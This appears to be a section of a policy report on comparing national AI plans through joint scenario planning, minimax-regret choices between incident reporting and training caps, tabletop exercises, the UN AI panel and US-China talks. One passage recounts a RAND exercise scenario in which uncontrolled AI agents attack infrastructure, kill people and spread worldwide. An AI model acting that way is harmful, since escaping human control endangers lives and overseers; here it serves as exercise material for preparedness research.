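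Scientists write the scenarios and check each one for consistency. Officials can question a step in a scenario or ask for another one, but no government should be able to remove a scenario because it is embarrassing. The OECD group had 65 members, and several said this was too many for everyone to contribute properly at meetings. A worldwide forum would need small writing teams from the start.

Each government next tests its own plan in private. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes a procedure that would suit this stage. Experts invited by American transport agencies assessed possible investments such as highways, rail lines and ports. Each group of 10 to 15 people worked with one scenario. Each member divided 100 points among the investments by how useful they would be in that scenario,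 and vetoed one to three as wasteful. Members then explained their votes and could change them. A ministry could assess its AI plan in the same way. Its officials might give 40 points to a national computing centre in a scenario where AI progresses quickly, and veto the same centre in one where progress stalls.

The transport groups met in the afternoon to compare results. They called an investment robust if it was useful in all or most of the futures and wasteful in none, and contingent if it was useful in some and wasteful in others. *AI Preparedness*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, applies a similar test to European policy. CFG's researchers assessed more than 40 measures against five AI futures and kept 20 that did well in all of them, such as hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay.

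These 20 measures are robust for Europe, but not necessarily for other countries. CFG wants European industries to become essential partners in the AI supply chain, and Clingendael (2025), a Dutch research institute, similarly recommends strengthening the "indispensability" of strategic industries in the Netherlands and the EU. In every scenario, such a measure might help Europe but make other countries more dependent on it. In a joint exercise, each government would therefore score the others' main measures as well as its own, because a government that tests its plan alone cannot learn how much the plan worries its neighbours.

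Finally, the group names early signs that a particular scenario is unfolding. A good sign is one that a trusted body can measure, with a threshold and a response agreed in advance. For example, governments might agree to meet within 30 days if independent testers found that AI could complete month-long software projects in half of its attempts.

| Step | Scientists decide | Officials decide |
|---|---|---|
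| Question | Whether research can help answer it | Which decision to study, and for what date |
| Uncertainties | Which outcomes are plausible | Which uncertainties matter most to their plans |
| Scenarios | What happens, and whether it is consistent | Whether to request more scenarios |
| Tests of national plans | What each measure would probably do | How much they value each effect |
| Comparison | Which differences come from beliefs about facts | What to disclose and negotiate |
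| Early signs and measures | Which signs they can measure, and how early | What response each sign should trigger |

This division follows Cass-Beggs and da Mota's distinction, made for regulation, between estimating an AI system's risks and deciding how much risk is acceptable. When officials don't want to disclose their scores, the exercise still works if they share only their ranking of the joint measures.

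### Choosing a measure without agreed probabilities

Governments that have compared their results may still disagree about how likely each future is. Minimax regret is a rule for choosing between options without estimating those probabilities. An option's regret in a given future is how much less valuable it is than the best option in that future. A government finds each option's largest regret across all the futures, then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

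Suppose states A and B can agree to report serious AI incidents to each other, agree to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, or make no agreement. State A has large AI companies, so it would lose a lot from a cap if AI progressed slowly and turned out to be fairly harmless. State B has fewer companies to protect. Officials in each state score the options for three futures, with higher numbers for better results. The regrets are in brackets.

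| State and option | Slow progress | Continued progress | Accelerating progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no agreement | 6 (0) | 4 (1) | 0 (6) | 6 |
| A: incident reporting | 5 (1) | 5 (0) | 3 (3) | 3 |
| A: training cap | 1 (5) | 3 (2) | 6 (0) | 5 |
| B: no agreement | 4 (0) | 2 (2) | 0 (6) | 6 |
| B: incident reporting | 4 (0) | 4 (0) | 2 (4) | 4 |
| B: training cap | 3 (1) | 4 (0) | 6 (0) | 1 |

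If progress is slow, A's best option is no agreement, worth 6. The cap is worth only 1, so its regret is 5. Under the minimax rule, A chooses incident reporting and B chooses the cap. Both rank no agreement last, because it would leave them with nothing if AI accelerated. They therefore have a reason to negotiate, although they want different agreements.

#### How different values change the choice

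A dislikes the cap mainly because it gives the cap a score of 1 under slow progress. If the negotiators designed a cap that rose automatically when AI proved easy to control, A might raise that score to 4. A's largest regret under the cap would then fall to 2, and both states would prefer the cap.

B's choice depends on whether the cap would work. If B's officials believed that A's companies could train large models in secret, they might lower the cap's value under accelerating progress from 6 to 2. Incident reporting would then cause B no regret in any future, and both states would choose it.

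They could also combine the measures by starting with incident reporting and imposing the cap only if an agreed early sign showed progress accelerating. If this worked perfectly, A would get 5, 5 and 6, and B would get 4, 4 and 6. The largest regret would be 1 for A and zero for B, so each state would do better than with its own first choice. Delegates settled the seabed-mining dispute in a similar way, with payments that rose with profits. But the combination fails if the sign appears too late, or if one state refuses the cap after the sign appears.

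#### What the rule leaves out

Minimax regret ignores probabilities even when governments have some idea of them. Suppose officials consider slow and continued progress equally likely and want the best result on average. A should then choose the cap over reporting if it thinks the chance of acceleration is above 50 per cent, while B should do so if it thinks the chance is above about 11 per cent. If both accept an estimate of 30 per cent, they will want different measures despite agreeing on the facts, so more research on AI progress will not help them much. If the evidence moved both to 60 per cent, they would both want the cap.

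The result also depends on which options are on the list. If someone proposed a complete halt to frontier training, A might value it at 0, 0 and 9. The best result under accelerating progress would then rise from 6 to 9, and reporting's largest regret would rise to 6. The cap's largest regret would stay at 5, so A would switch from reporting to the cap, even though it does not want the halt and the other two measures have not changed. Whoever draws up the list therefore has some influence over the outcome, so governments should agree on the options before they score them.

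Another limitation is that the scores assume both states keep their promises. Game theory, by contrast, examines how each state's result depends on what the other does. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. The regret table cannot be used to test that argument because it has no entry for a state that keeps the agreement while its rival breaks it.

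The United States has considered a modest version of incident reporting. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy report in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that American officials announced plans for an AI incident line with China before the two countries' presidents met in Washington in September. The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

### The Mont Fleur scenarios in South Africa

The best-known case of political opponents building scenarios together comes from South Africa. Between Nelson Mandela's release from prison in February 1990 and the first elections open to all races in April 1994, the white-minority government negotiated with the African National Congress (ANC) and others over a new constitution. In 1991 Pieter le Roux, an economist, brought together 22 politicians, activists, trade unionists, academics and business people at the Mont Fleur conference centre near Cape Town. Global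 Business Network's *The Mont Fleur Scenarios* (1992) contains their report and a later account by their facilitator, Adam Kahane, then at the oil company Shell.

The team met for three workshops of three days each between September 1991 and March 1992. Members took part in a personal capacity. They began with 30 possible stories about the next ten years, including a revolution, a right-wing revolt and economic growth through repression. They could reject a story for being implausible or inconsistent, but not because they disliked it. One story, in which the Chinese army helped to liberate South Africa, failed this test. The team cut the list to nine stories in the first round and later to four, which follow from three yes-or-no questions.

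| Scenario | Negotiated settlement? | Rapid, decisive transition? | Sustainable policies? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrich | No | – | – | Unrepresentative government, unrest and decline |
| Lame Duck | Yes | No | – | A weak coalition that investors do not trust |
| Icarus | Yes | Yes | No | Overspending, then economic collapse |
| Flight of the Flamingos | Yes | Yes | Yes | Democracy and shared growth |

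The team published a 14-page newspaper supplement and a 30-minute video, and presented the scenarios to more than 50 groups, including the leaders of the ANC. President F. W. de Klerk reportedly responded, "I am not an Ostrich." The Icarus scenario, which warned against rapid public spending, was uncomfortable for the left because some of its leading economists had helped to write it. The government elected in 1994 surprised many people with its cautious budgets. Kahane adds that the scenarios led at least one party to reconsider its approach to the constitutional talks, but he doesn't name the party.

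Kahane had an interest in the project's reputation, but his claims for it are fairly modest. He writes that it did not resolve the crisis, and that it helped create a common vocabulary alongside dozens of other forums. Foresight for Development's *Scenarios of change in South Africa* lists several other scenario exercises, from a 1980s study by the mining company Anglo American to projects by banks and insurers in the early 1990s. Nobody can separate the effect of Mont Fleur from theirs, or from the pressure on both sides to reach a settlement.

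Some of the method would transfer to AI. The rule that members could argue only about whether a scenario was plausible would help officials from rival states discuss futures that their governments prefer not to mention. Kahane also recommends keeping scenario work separate from formal negotiations, because people speak more freely when they aren't committing to anything.

Other features would transfer less well. Three of the four stories are warnings and the fourth is the outcome the team hoped for, so the set amounts to an argument for one route. Governments with different aims for AI would probably reject such a set. The South Africans also had to keep living in the same country and had negotiations where they could use their ideas, whereas a government that dislikes an AI exercise can leave.

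### Do scenarios improve judgement?

Phadnis and colleagues searched for experiments on scenario planning and found only three, all with students. Two tested confidence and reached opposite results. After using scenarios, business students gave wider ranges for figures such as profits, which suggests they had become less sure of their forecasts. Psychology students who read scenarios about matters such as world population became more confident in their forecasts for the next five decades. Of these two experiments, only the one with psychology students had a control group.

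The third, *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013), involved 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced the framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. It also improved decisions more than traditional planning tools did, although Phadnis and colleagues note that the students rated the quality themselves.

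Phadnis and colleagues then ran three experiments with the transport experts. The experts recommended for or against each investment before the workshop, and in the first two experiments they also stated their confidence. They answered the same questions again after seeing the results from all the scenarios. In those two experiments, 55 and 69 per cent of the judgements changed, but the experts were no more or less confident overall, and in the second their confidence averaged 81 per cent both before and after. Scenario planning therefore does not seem to correct overconfidence.

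Working with a single scenario tended to turn the experts against investments that their group considered wasteful in that future. Of the changed judgements about those investments, 69 per cent became less favourable, compared with 53 per cent of all changed judgements. Experts who had been certain at the start were much less likely to change their minds.

In the third experiment, 27 experts chose between more and less flexible ways to invest. Before the workshop, 65 per cent of their recommendations were for the least flexible option, which committed money to specific projects. After they had seen several scenarios, the share fell to 50 per cent. For AI, a similar shift would favour agreements with review dates and conditions, such as reporting combined with a cap.

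These experiments had no control group because the agencies wanted advice from everyone. Some of the change may therefore have come from a day of discussion with other experts. The participants also used the scenarios only once and were not accountable for the results. *Overcoming strategic persistence* adds some laboratory evidence from a business simulation in which players had to change strategy to succeed. Working with several scenarios helped players abandon a strategy that had stopped working, although the effect depended on how well they had been doing before.

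On this evidence, scenarios can change what people recommend and make them somewhat more flexible. But none of the experiments involved officials defending their countries' interests in front of a rival, and such officials may find it much harder to change their minds.

### AI crisis exercises with officials

Several governments have sent officials to tabletop exercises on AI, in which participants talk through their response to an invented crisis. RAND, an American research organisation, has run the largest published series. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a cyberattack scenario, and *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a biological one. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how RAND's European branch used a similar format with Britain's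 AI Security Institute and Mila.

| Source | Sessions | Participants | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | 4 in the United States | 50 current and former officials and analysts | A cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controls |
| Shenk and colleagues | 10 in the United States | 119 officials, analysts and other experts | A pandemic from an AI-designed virus, and a race to acquire similar weapons |
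| Shamir and colleagues | 1 each in Germany, the Netherlands and France | 15 to 20 senior officials each | Criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks |

In the American cyberattack exercise, participants played the president's senior security advisers for two hours. In the first round, an attack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, participants learned that AI agents had acted on their own and were spreading around the world.

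The participants' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If the AI agents were out of control, they wanted to work with China quickly to shut down networks. The United States could not easily do both, so wrongly blaming China in the first week might have ruined the cooperation it needed in the second week. Participants also looked for "no-regret" measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as better defences for critical infrastructure. These resemble robust measures, but they could still cause regret in the technical sense if spending the money elsewhere would have done more good.

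In the European exercises, officials played cabinet ministers whose government had publicly funded the AI company behind the problem. They found it hard to act against the company, partly because doing so meant admitting their own failure. They also depended on the company's account of the risks, because they could not test the model themselves. In the second round, anyone could download a rival model with similar abilities, so pressure on the first company was no longer enough. Officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and afterwards wanted thresholds agreed in advance. They also concluded that international negotiations were too slow to begin during a crisis.

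Participants in the biological exercise ranked better outbreak surveillance as the most important need. They had more trouble deciding whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them.

The European exercises drew their scenario from the International AI Safety Report, so scientific assessments can already supply material for such exercises. But in each session, participants considered the crisis from only one government's position. The Americans could say they would call Beijing, but the exercise could not show whether Chinese officials would answer or what they would want in return. A joint exercise would let participants put those questions to Chinese officials.

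### Who attends, and what they remember

The results of an exercise depend heavily on who takes part. Of the 50 participants in the American cyberattack exercise, 33 were analysts and only 17 were current or former officials. One session had 11 analysts and one official, and another had only officials. Mont Fleur had a more serious gap because it did not include the Inkatha Freedom Party, an important opponent of the emerging settlement. Kahane counts the party's absence as a failure.

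Rival governments are the hardest participants to get. In October 2026, the G7's finance ministers approved joint exercises on AI-enabled attacks on banks (Sellers, *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*, 2026), but the G7 includes neither China nor Russia. Officials had not announced a date for the exercises, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an exercise for NATO defence attachés in which the organisers used an AI system to play Russia. Attachés and outside specialists judged how plausible its behaviour was and did not always agree. A government may find weaknesses in its own plan by using an AI stand-in, but it cannot learn from one what the real government would accept.

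Repeating the same scenario with different groups would reduce this problem. RAND's American format takes two hours and participants need no preparation, so even a government that refused to attend a joint session could run it on its own. If Chinese, Indian and American officials used the same scenario separately and published only their preferred responses, organisers could at least see where those responses conflicted.

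Vivid stories cause a different problem, because each detail makes a scenario easier to imagine but less likely to come true exactly as written. If a story needs three independent events, each with a 70 per cent chance, its overall chance is only 34 per cent. Readers may not adjust for this, and the transport experts' judgements changed with the scenario they had read. A memorable name like Ostrich also helps a story spread, whether or not the story is likely.

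Organisers can limit the distortion by giving every scenario the same length and level of detail, and by showing every delegation the full set before it recommends anything. They should not let a delegation spend the whole exercise on the future it already fears or hopes for. These precautions will not remove the effect altogether, because a story about rogue AI agents is bound to be more gripping than one about slow progress.

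### Have exercises changed policy?

There is little evidence that scenario exercises change what governments do. One of the clearer examples is a four-hour exercise on an AI security incident that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, held in June 2024. More than 50 experts from American and foreign government offices and companies took part, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). The exercise helped CISA develop a playbook for sharing information about such incidents, according to SoS-VO's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. The playbook is useful, but producing one is a much smaller step than changing a national plan.

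The Ottawa workshop concluded that governments should prepare for AGI or more powerful systems within five years. The Network for Strategic Analysis's *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider* cites the workshop to argue for treating advanced AI as a security risk. It also mentions that more than 30 Canadian members of parliament and senators have called superintelligence a national security priority, though they may well have reached that view without the workshop.

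The benefits of scenario exercises are hard to observe, because an official who avoids a mistake leaves no record of it. Supporters can fairly point this out, but they could say the same of an exercise that achieved nothing. Phadnis and colleagues mention a study that linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits in companies, but they point out that successful companies may be more likely to use it.

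A forum could collect better evidence with little effort. Each delegation would write down its preferred measures and its reasons before and after the exercise, as the transport experts did. It would seal both records if they were sensitive. A year later, it would report which measures its government had adopted, dropped or changed. If the records showed no difference after two or three rounds, governments would have good reason to spend the time on something else.

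## Why are states reluctant to share such a forum?

When the General Assembly appointed the UN panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026, the United States insisted on a recorded vote. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia, according to Newsday. The other 72 UN member states did not vote, perhaps for reasons unrelated to AI.

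Very few governments openly oppose a shared scientific panel. But one of the two that voted against this one has most of the world's AI computing power, and the governments that voted in favour wanted different things from it.

### What governments said in February

The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, objected "with sovereignty in mind" and called the panel and the Global Dialogue an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Newsday reports that the United States also would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that it thought the selection of members had not been transparent.

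The panel has no authority over AI, so the first reason makes more sense as a worry about what the UN might do later. The complaint about selection is stronger. Secretary-General António Guterres said that three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates. But governments could vote only on the whole list, and outsiders cannot tell why one candidate was chosen over another. The list did include two American academics, from the universities of Minnesota and Colorado.

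Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Its delegate said Neznamov had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest. Members must serve in a personal capacity, but a government at war with the state that nominated a member will find that rule reassuring only if outsiders can check the member's interests.

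China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, called for their fair inclusion in AI governance and regretted that anyone had requested a vote. The EU stressed scientific excellence and independence. The United Kingdom made the most specific request, urging the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the procedures. The panel's first report, in July, did not include those procedures.

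These requests are compatible in principle, since a panel can study capacity-building and still be independent. But asking it to prioritize one subject is a mild form of the government influence that the EU wants to keep out. In Geneva, the EU said the panel must work free of external pressure because governments were basing decisions on "projections, on advocacy, on competitive pressure" (the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026)).

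### The American withdrawals

A month before the vote, the United States had begun a much larger retreat from international organisations. In a memorandum of 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 of them, including the IPCC, the biodiversity body IPBES, the UN climate convention and the UN University, whose staff help the UN panel draft its reports.

The IPCC is not based on a treaty, so in practice leaving it means that American officials stop attending and the government stops paying. American scientists can still write for it, because observer organisations may nominate authors, but the government gives up its place in the plenary, where it used to argue over individual sentences.

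The United States gives up little by opposing the UN panel, because the panel has no plenary where governments could argue over the text. A powerful government that distrusts the panel therefore has little reason to stay involved.

The United States still takes part in some international talks on AI. The White House sent an adviser to the Global Dialogue in July, and the administration has held talks on AI with China, the most powerful of the authoritarian governments it warned about. The administration therefore seems to object mainly to forums where other governments can outvote it, and less to discussing AI with rivals.

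### Does assessment lead to regulation?

At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, 2026). President Xi called there for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). A government that regards most international rules on AI as a threat may well see a scientific panel as the first step toward them.

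An international scientific assessment has preceded a treaty before. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and governments signed the climate convention two years later. Secretary-General Guterres, who chose the UN panel's members, also opened the Geneva meeting with a call for a global system of AI governance. Tanner and colleagues recount that he wanted all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. An American official could reasonably doubt that the scientific work is separate from his campaign.

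The usual reply is that the panel may not prescribe policy. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), a commentary from the British research institute Chatham House, adds that the UN's dialogue cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China. This is correct, but it does not address indirect influence. Participants in a July discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that risk categories from the international safety reports now appear in Chinese AI law. A Californian law that requires companies to report AI incidents also draws partly on the International AI Safety Report.

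Assessments affect regulation when legislators choose to use them. The United States cannot prevent this by staying away from the panel, as California's law shows, and American companies have to obey the laws of the other countries where they do business. If American officials commented on drafts, they could at least challenge weak evidence before other countries relied on it. This seems a better answer to Washington than saying that the panel has no power.

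### Secrecy about capabilities and plans

A government that explains its AI plans to a forum may reveal what its systems can do, which foreign suppliers it depends on, or what it fears. Lovelace told the General Assembly that these technologies would determine economic and strategic competition this century, and officials who believe this have good reasons to disclose little about their plans.

Some former American officials think the benefits of talking outweigh the risks, since safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). But Chinese officials can read this argument too, and it may make them more guarded.

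A forum can reduce the problem by asking for less information. A government can say how capable it expects AI to be in 2030 without disclosing where a data centre is or how well a secret model performs. But officials may still give a misleading answer if doing so would benefit them.

#### Why governments may misreport their plans

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled how much one party can learn from another when statements carry no direct penalty and nobody can check them. The model serves only as an illustration here, since it was not about diplomacy over AI.

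Suppose country A has decided how strictly to limit its frontier AI developers. Its strictness, *x*, lies between 0 (no limits) and 1 (the strictest possible). Country B knows only that every value is equally likely. A makes a statement about its plan, and B then chooses its own strictness, *y*.

B wants to match A, so its loss is (*y* − *x*)². A wants B to be a little stricter than A is, so A's loss is (*y* − *x* − *b*)², where the bias *b* measures how far their interests differ.

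If B believed A's exact figures, A would exaggerate. With a bias of 0.1 and a true value of 0.5, A would announce 0.6. B would expect this and discount the figure, so A would exaggerate further, and B would soon learn nothing from exact figures.

Vague statements can still be honest. With the same bias, A can credibly say whether its limits are "loose", meaning below 0.3, or "strict", meaning above 0.3. B's best response is the middle of the range, which is 0.15 for loose limits and 0.65 for strict ones. If A's true value is 0.2, it wants B to choose 0.3. Since 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is, A has no reason to lie. The dividing line has to be 0.3 because, if A's true value is 0.3, it wants B to choose 0.4, which is equally far from both responses.

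More messages are possible when the bias is smaller. For A to be honest, each range must be 4*b* wider than the one below it. If the lowest range has width *w*, then *N* ranges have a total width of *Nw* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1), which must equal 1. Because *w* must be positive, *N* messages are possible only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1.

| Bias *b* | Most messages B can distinguish | 2*bN*(*N* − 1) for that number | The same with one more message |
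|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.84 | 1.12 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 |

With a bias of 0.3, A would say the same thing whatever it planned, so B would learn nothing. The numbers are upper limits on how much B can learn. If B ignores everything A says, A has no reason to make its statements informative, and B learns nothing even when the bias is small.

Real governments differ from the model in several ways. Nobody can measure their bias, they meet repeatedly, and a minister who lies may face consequences later. Governments also speak to several audiences at once. A minister may want to sound strict to foreign governments and relaxed to companies at home, which is hard to do in one speech.

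Under the model, prepared statements like those in Geneva should still be reasonably reliable on subjects where governments' interests are fairly close, such as shared definitions or training officials. Interests are further apart on limits for frontier developers, so analysts should give more weight there to evidence that others can check, such as laws, budgets and outside tests. This evidence would serve the same purpose as the monitoring stations in the European sulphur talks.

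### Military AI

If the UN panel and the Global Dialogue had covered military AI, the major military powers would probably not have accepted them, and delegates might have spent both days in Geneva arguing about weapons.

Excluding military matters from the forum has a drawback, because armed forces and civilians often use systems from the same companies. Tanner and colleagues describe a presidential memorandum of June 2026 that orders American security agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. An account of the American AI agenda that omitted this order would miss an important part of what the US government expects from its developers. A government considering a cap on training would also have to consider its armed forces, even if its delegates could not mention them.

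Governments can discuss military AI elsewhere, as the United States and China have begun to do. The civilian forum could also let a government say that part of its plan is military without describing that part. Analysts would then at least know that their comparison was incomplete.

### Computing power and expertise

The United States and China together have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. They can deal with many questions about frontier AI between themselves and may see little to gain from a meeting of 193 governments. Other governments may fear that a shared assessment will become the basis for safety requirements that only the leaders in AI can meet. Chatham House notes that many of these governments have little influence over technical standards and must choose between proprietary American systems and Chinese models that anyone can download.

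Smaller countries have some bargaining power because the leading AI countries need their markets, their minerals and, in the case of the Netherlands, the machines that make advanced chips. Smaller countries can also pool resources. Brazil's national AI plan supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, according to Chatham House. By comparing plans, such countries could find out which of them share needs and might negotiate together.

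Lack of expertise is harder to overcome. Guterres said the panel would let all member states engage "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity. This is optimistic, because the panel's reports would give every ministry the same facts but not the staff to question them. A minister without advisers may prefer to avoid a forum where better-prepared delegations would set the terms of discussion.

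Costa Rica made a more practical proposal in Geneva for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Governments would agree on terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documents, compatible incident reports and ways to test AI in several languages. A small ministry could use these tools directly. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology also launched an initiative in July inviting organisations worldwide to share their testing capacity. Countries without laboratories might benefit considerably, although many Western governments would hesitate to rely on tests from a Chinese state institute.

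### Evidence that companies hold

Participants in the July discussion said that outsiders can learn little about how frontier developers reduce risks internally, beyond what the companies choose to publish.

The US government knows more about frontier AI models than most governments do. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily give federal agencies up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The US government therefore needs a shared assessment less than other governments do, and it may not want to give up its advantage.

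Company executives have little need for the panel either, because they can already make their case to political leaders without handing over any data. Six AI companies attended a working lunch with G7 leaders in France in June. In July, the AI for Good Global Commission, a body of about 44 members under the ITU, held its first meeting with executives and heads of state.

Some participants proposed separating what companies must publish from what they show only to trusted evaluators, which is the best available answer. A scientific panel could then use the evaluators' conclusions without seeing the models. Someone would have to require companies to cooperate, though, and most of the leading companies are American. Other large markets could make cooperation a condition of doing business there, but they would risk losing access to the newest systems.

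### Two rival forums

China and the United States have each started their own group. Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, with headquarters planned for Shanghai. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Chinese officials present it as a partnership that helps countries build their own AI capacity rather than an exclusive club.

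The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Its declaration is not binding. Ten partners joined in June 2026, including Chile, Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, for a total of 24. The first funding round covers three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million, beginning with a trial at Panama's ports to speed up shipments of chips and minerals.

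The experts whose discussion Tanner and colleagues summarise were not much impressed by either WAICO or Pax Silica. They noted that WAICO had no Western signatories and few African ones, and thought it was more about appearances than clear commitments. In their view, Chinese companies had done more for poorer countries by releasing free models than Chinese diplomats had through WAICO. They also said that Pax Silica had no public roadmap. Many of its members mainly wanted assurances that they could keep using American frontier models, because the US government had held up the release of one, Anthropic's Fable 5.

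Neither group was set up to assess evidence or compare national plans. They compete with the UN mainly by promising things governments want, such as models, training, chips and investment, while the UN panel can offer only reports. A minister with a small staff will probably send people to the meetings that might bring in money.

These groups also can't examine how their members' plans affect outsiders. Suppose the members of Pax Silica plan to stop buying Chinese rare earths, while the members of WAICO plan to run their public services on Chinese models. Each plan could affect prices and supplies for the other group, but neither includes the officials who could point this out. Some participants worried that having both groups would encourage governments to see AI governance as a choice between two camps.

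### Talks between the United States and China

The two governments have discussed AI directly, with long interruptions.

| Date | Who met | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials, in Geneva | First official talks |
| Late 2024 | Biden and Xi, in Lima | Humans to control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi, in Beijing | Agreement to hold official talks again |
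| August 2026 | Officials and private experts, in Beijing | General call for cooperation |
| September 2026 | Trade officials, in the United States | First AI talks within the trade negotiations |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi, in Washington | A regular dialogue and a channel for incidents |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, in Shenzhen | Humans to be involved in major military decisions |

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the first attempt, the Geneva channel, ended with the change of administration in Washington. The delegations had also been badly matched. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to the think tank Brookings. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests this was because Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to stabilise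 relations, while Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing risks.

China's foreign ministry announced new AI talks with the United States after Trump's visit to Beijing (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks on the technology while it advanced so fast (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). The first session took place during a round of trade consultations, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

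#### The incident channel

After the September summit, each government announced the dialogue and the incident channel in its own statement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical except for the dialogue's name. It is the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the American text, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI, and the "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese text. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". The difference is harmless here, but it shows why analysts comparing national plans should check each side's own text.

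On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). These details matter because an official who receives a warning at night needs to know whether to wake a minister, and the sender needs to know that the other side will not read the warning as a threat.

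#### The understanding on military decisions

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. His account, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention the testing methods or the incident channel. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

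The promise goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean that an officer studies the evidence for an hour or presses a button after two seconds. Neither government can easily check how the other's armed forces make decisions, so for now the promise does little to bind them, although a leader who broke it openly would lose some trust.

That same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. At least some of the AI talks have taken place within the trade negotiations, so a quarrel over tariffs could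 interrupt the AI talks too.

#### Unofficial talks

Officials and private experts from both countries also meet in "Track 1.5" talks, which fall between official diplomacy (Track 1) and private discussion (Track 2). About 40 people attended a session in Beijing in August 2026, hosted by the Chinese Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, an American organisation. The subjects included AI, trade, health care and food security (Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026)).

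People can test ideas in such meetings without committing their governments. A scholar at Tsinghua has suggested that the two countries hold joint or parallel scenario exercises on AI risks, along with technical exchanges on testing. Parallel exercises would probably be easier to arrange.

### What small groups can and cannot replace

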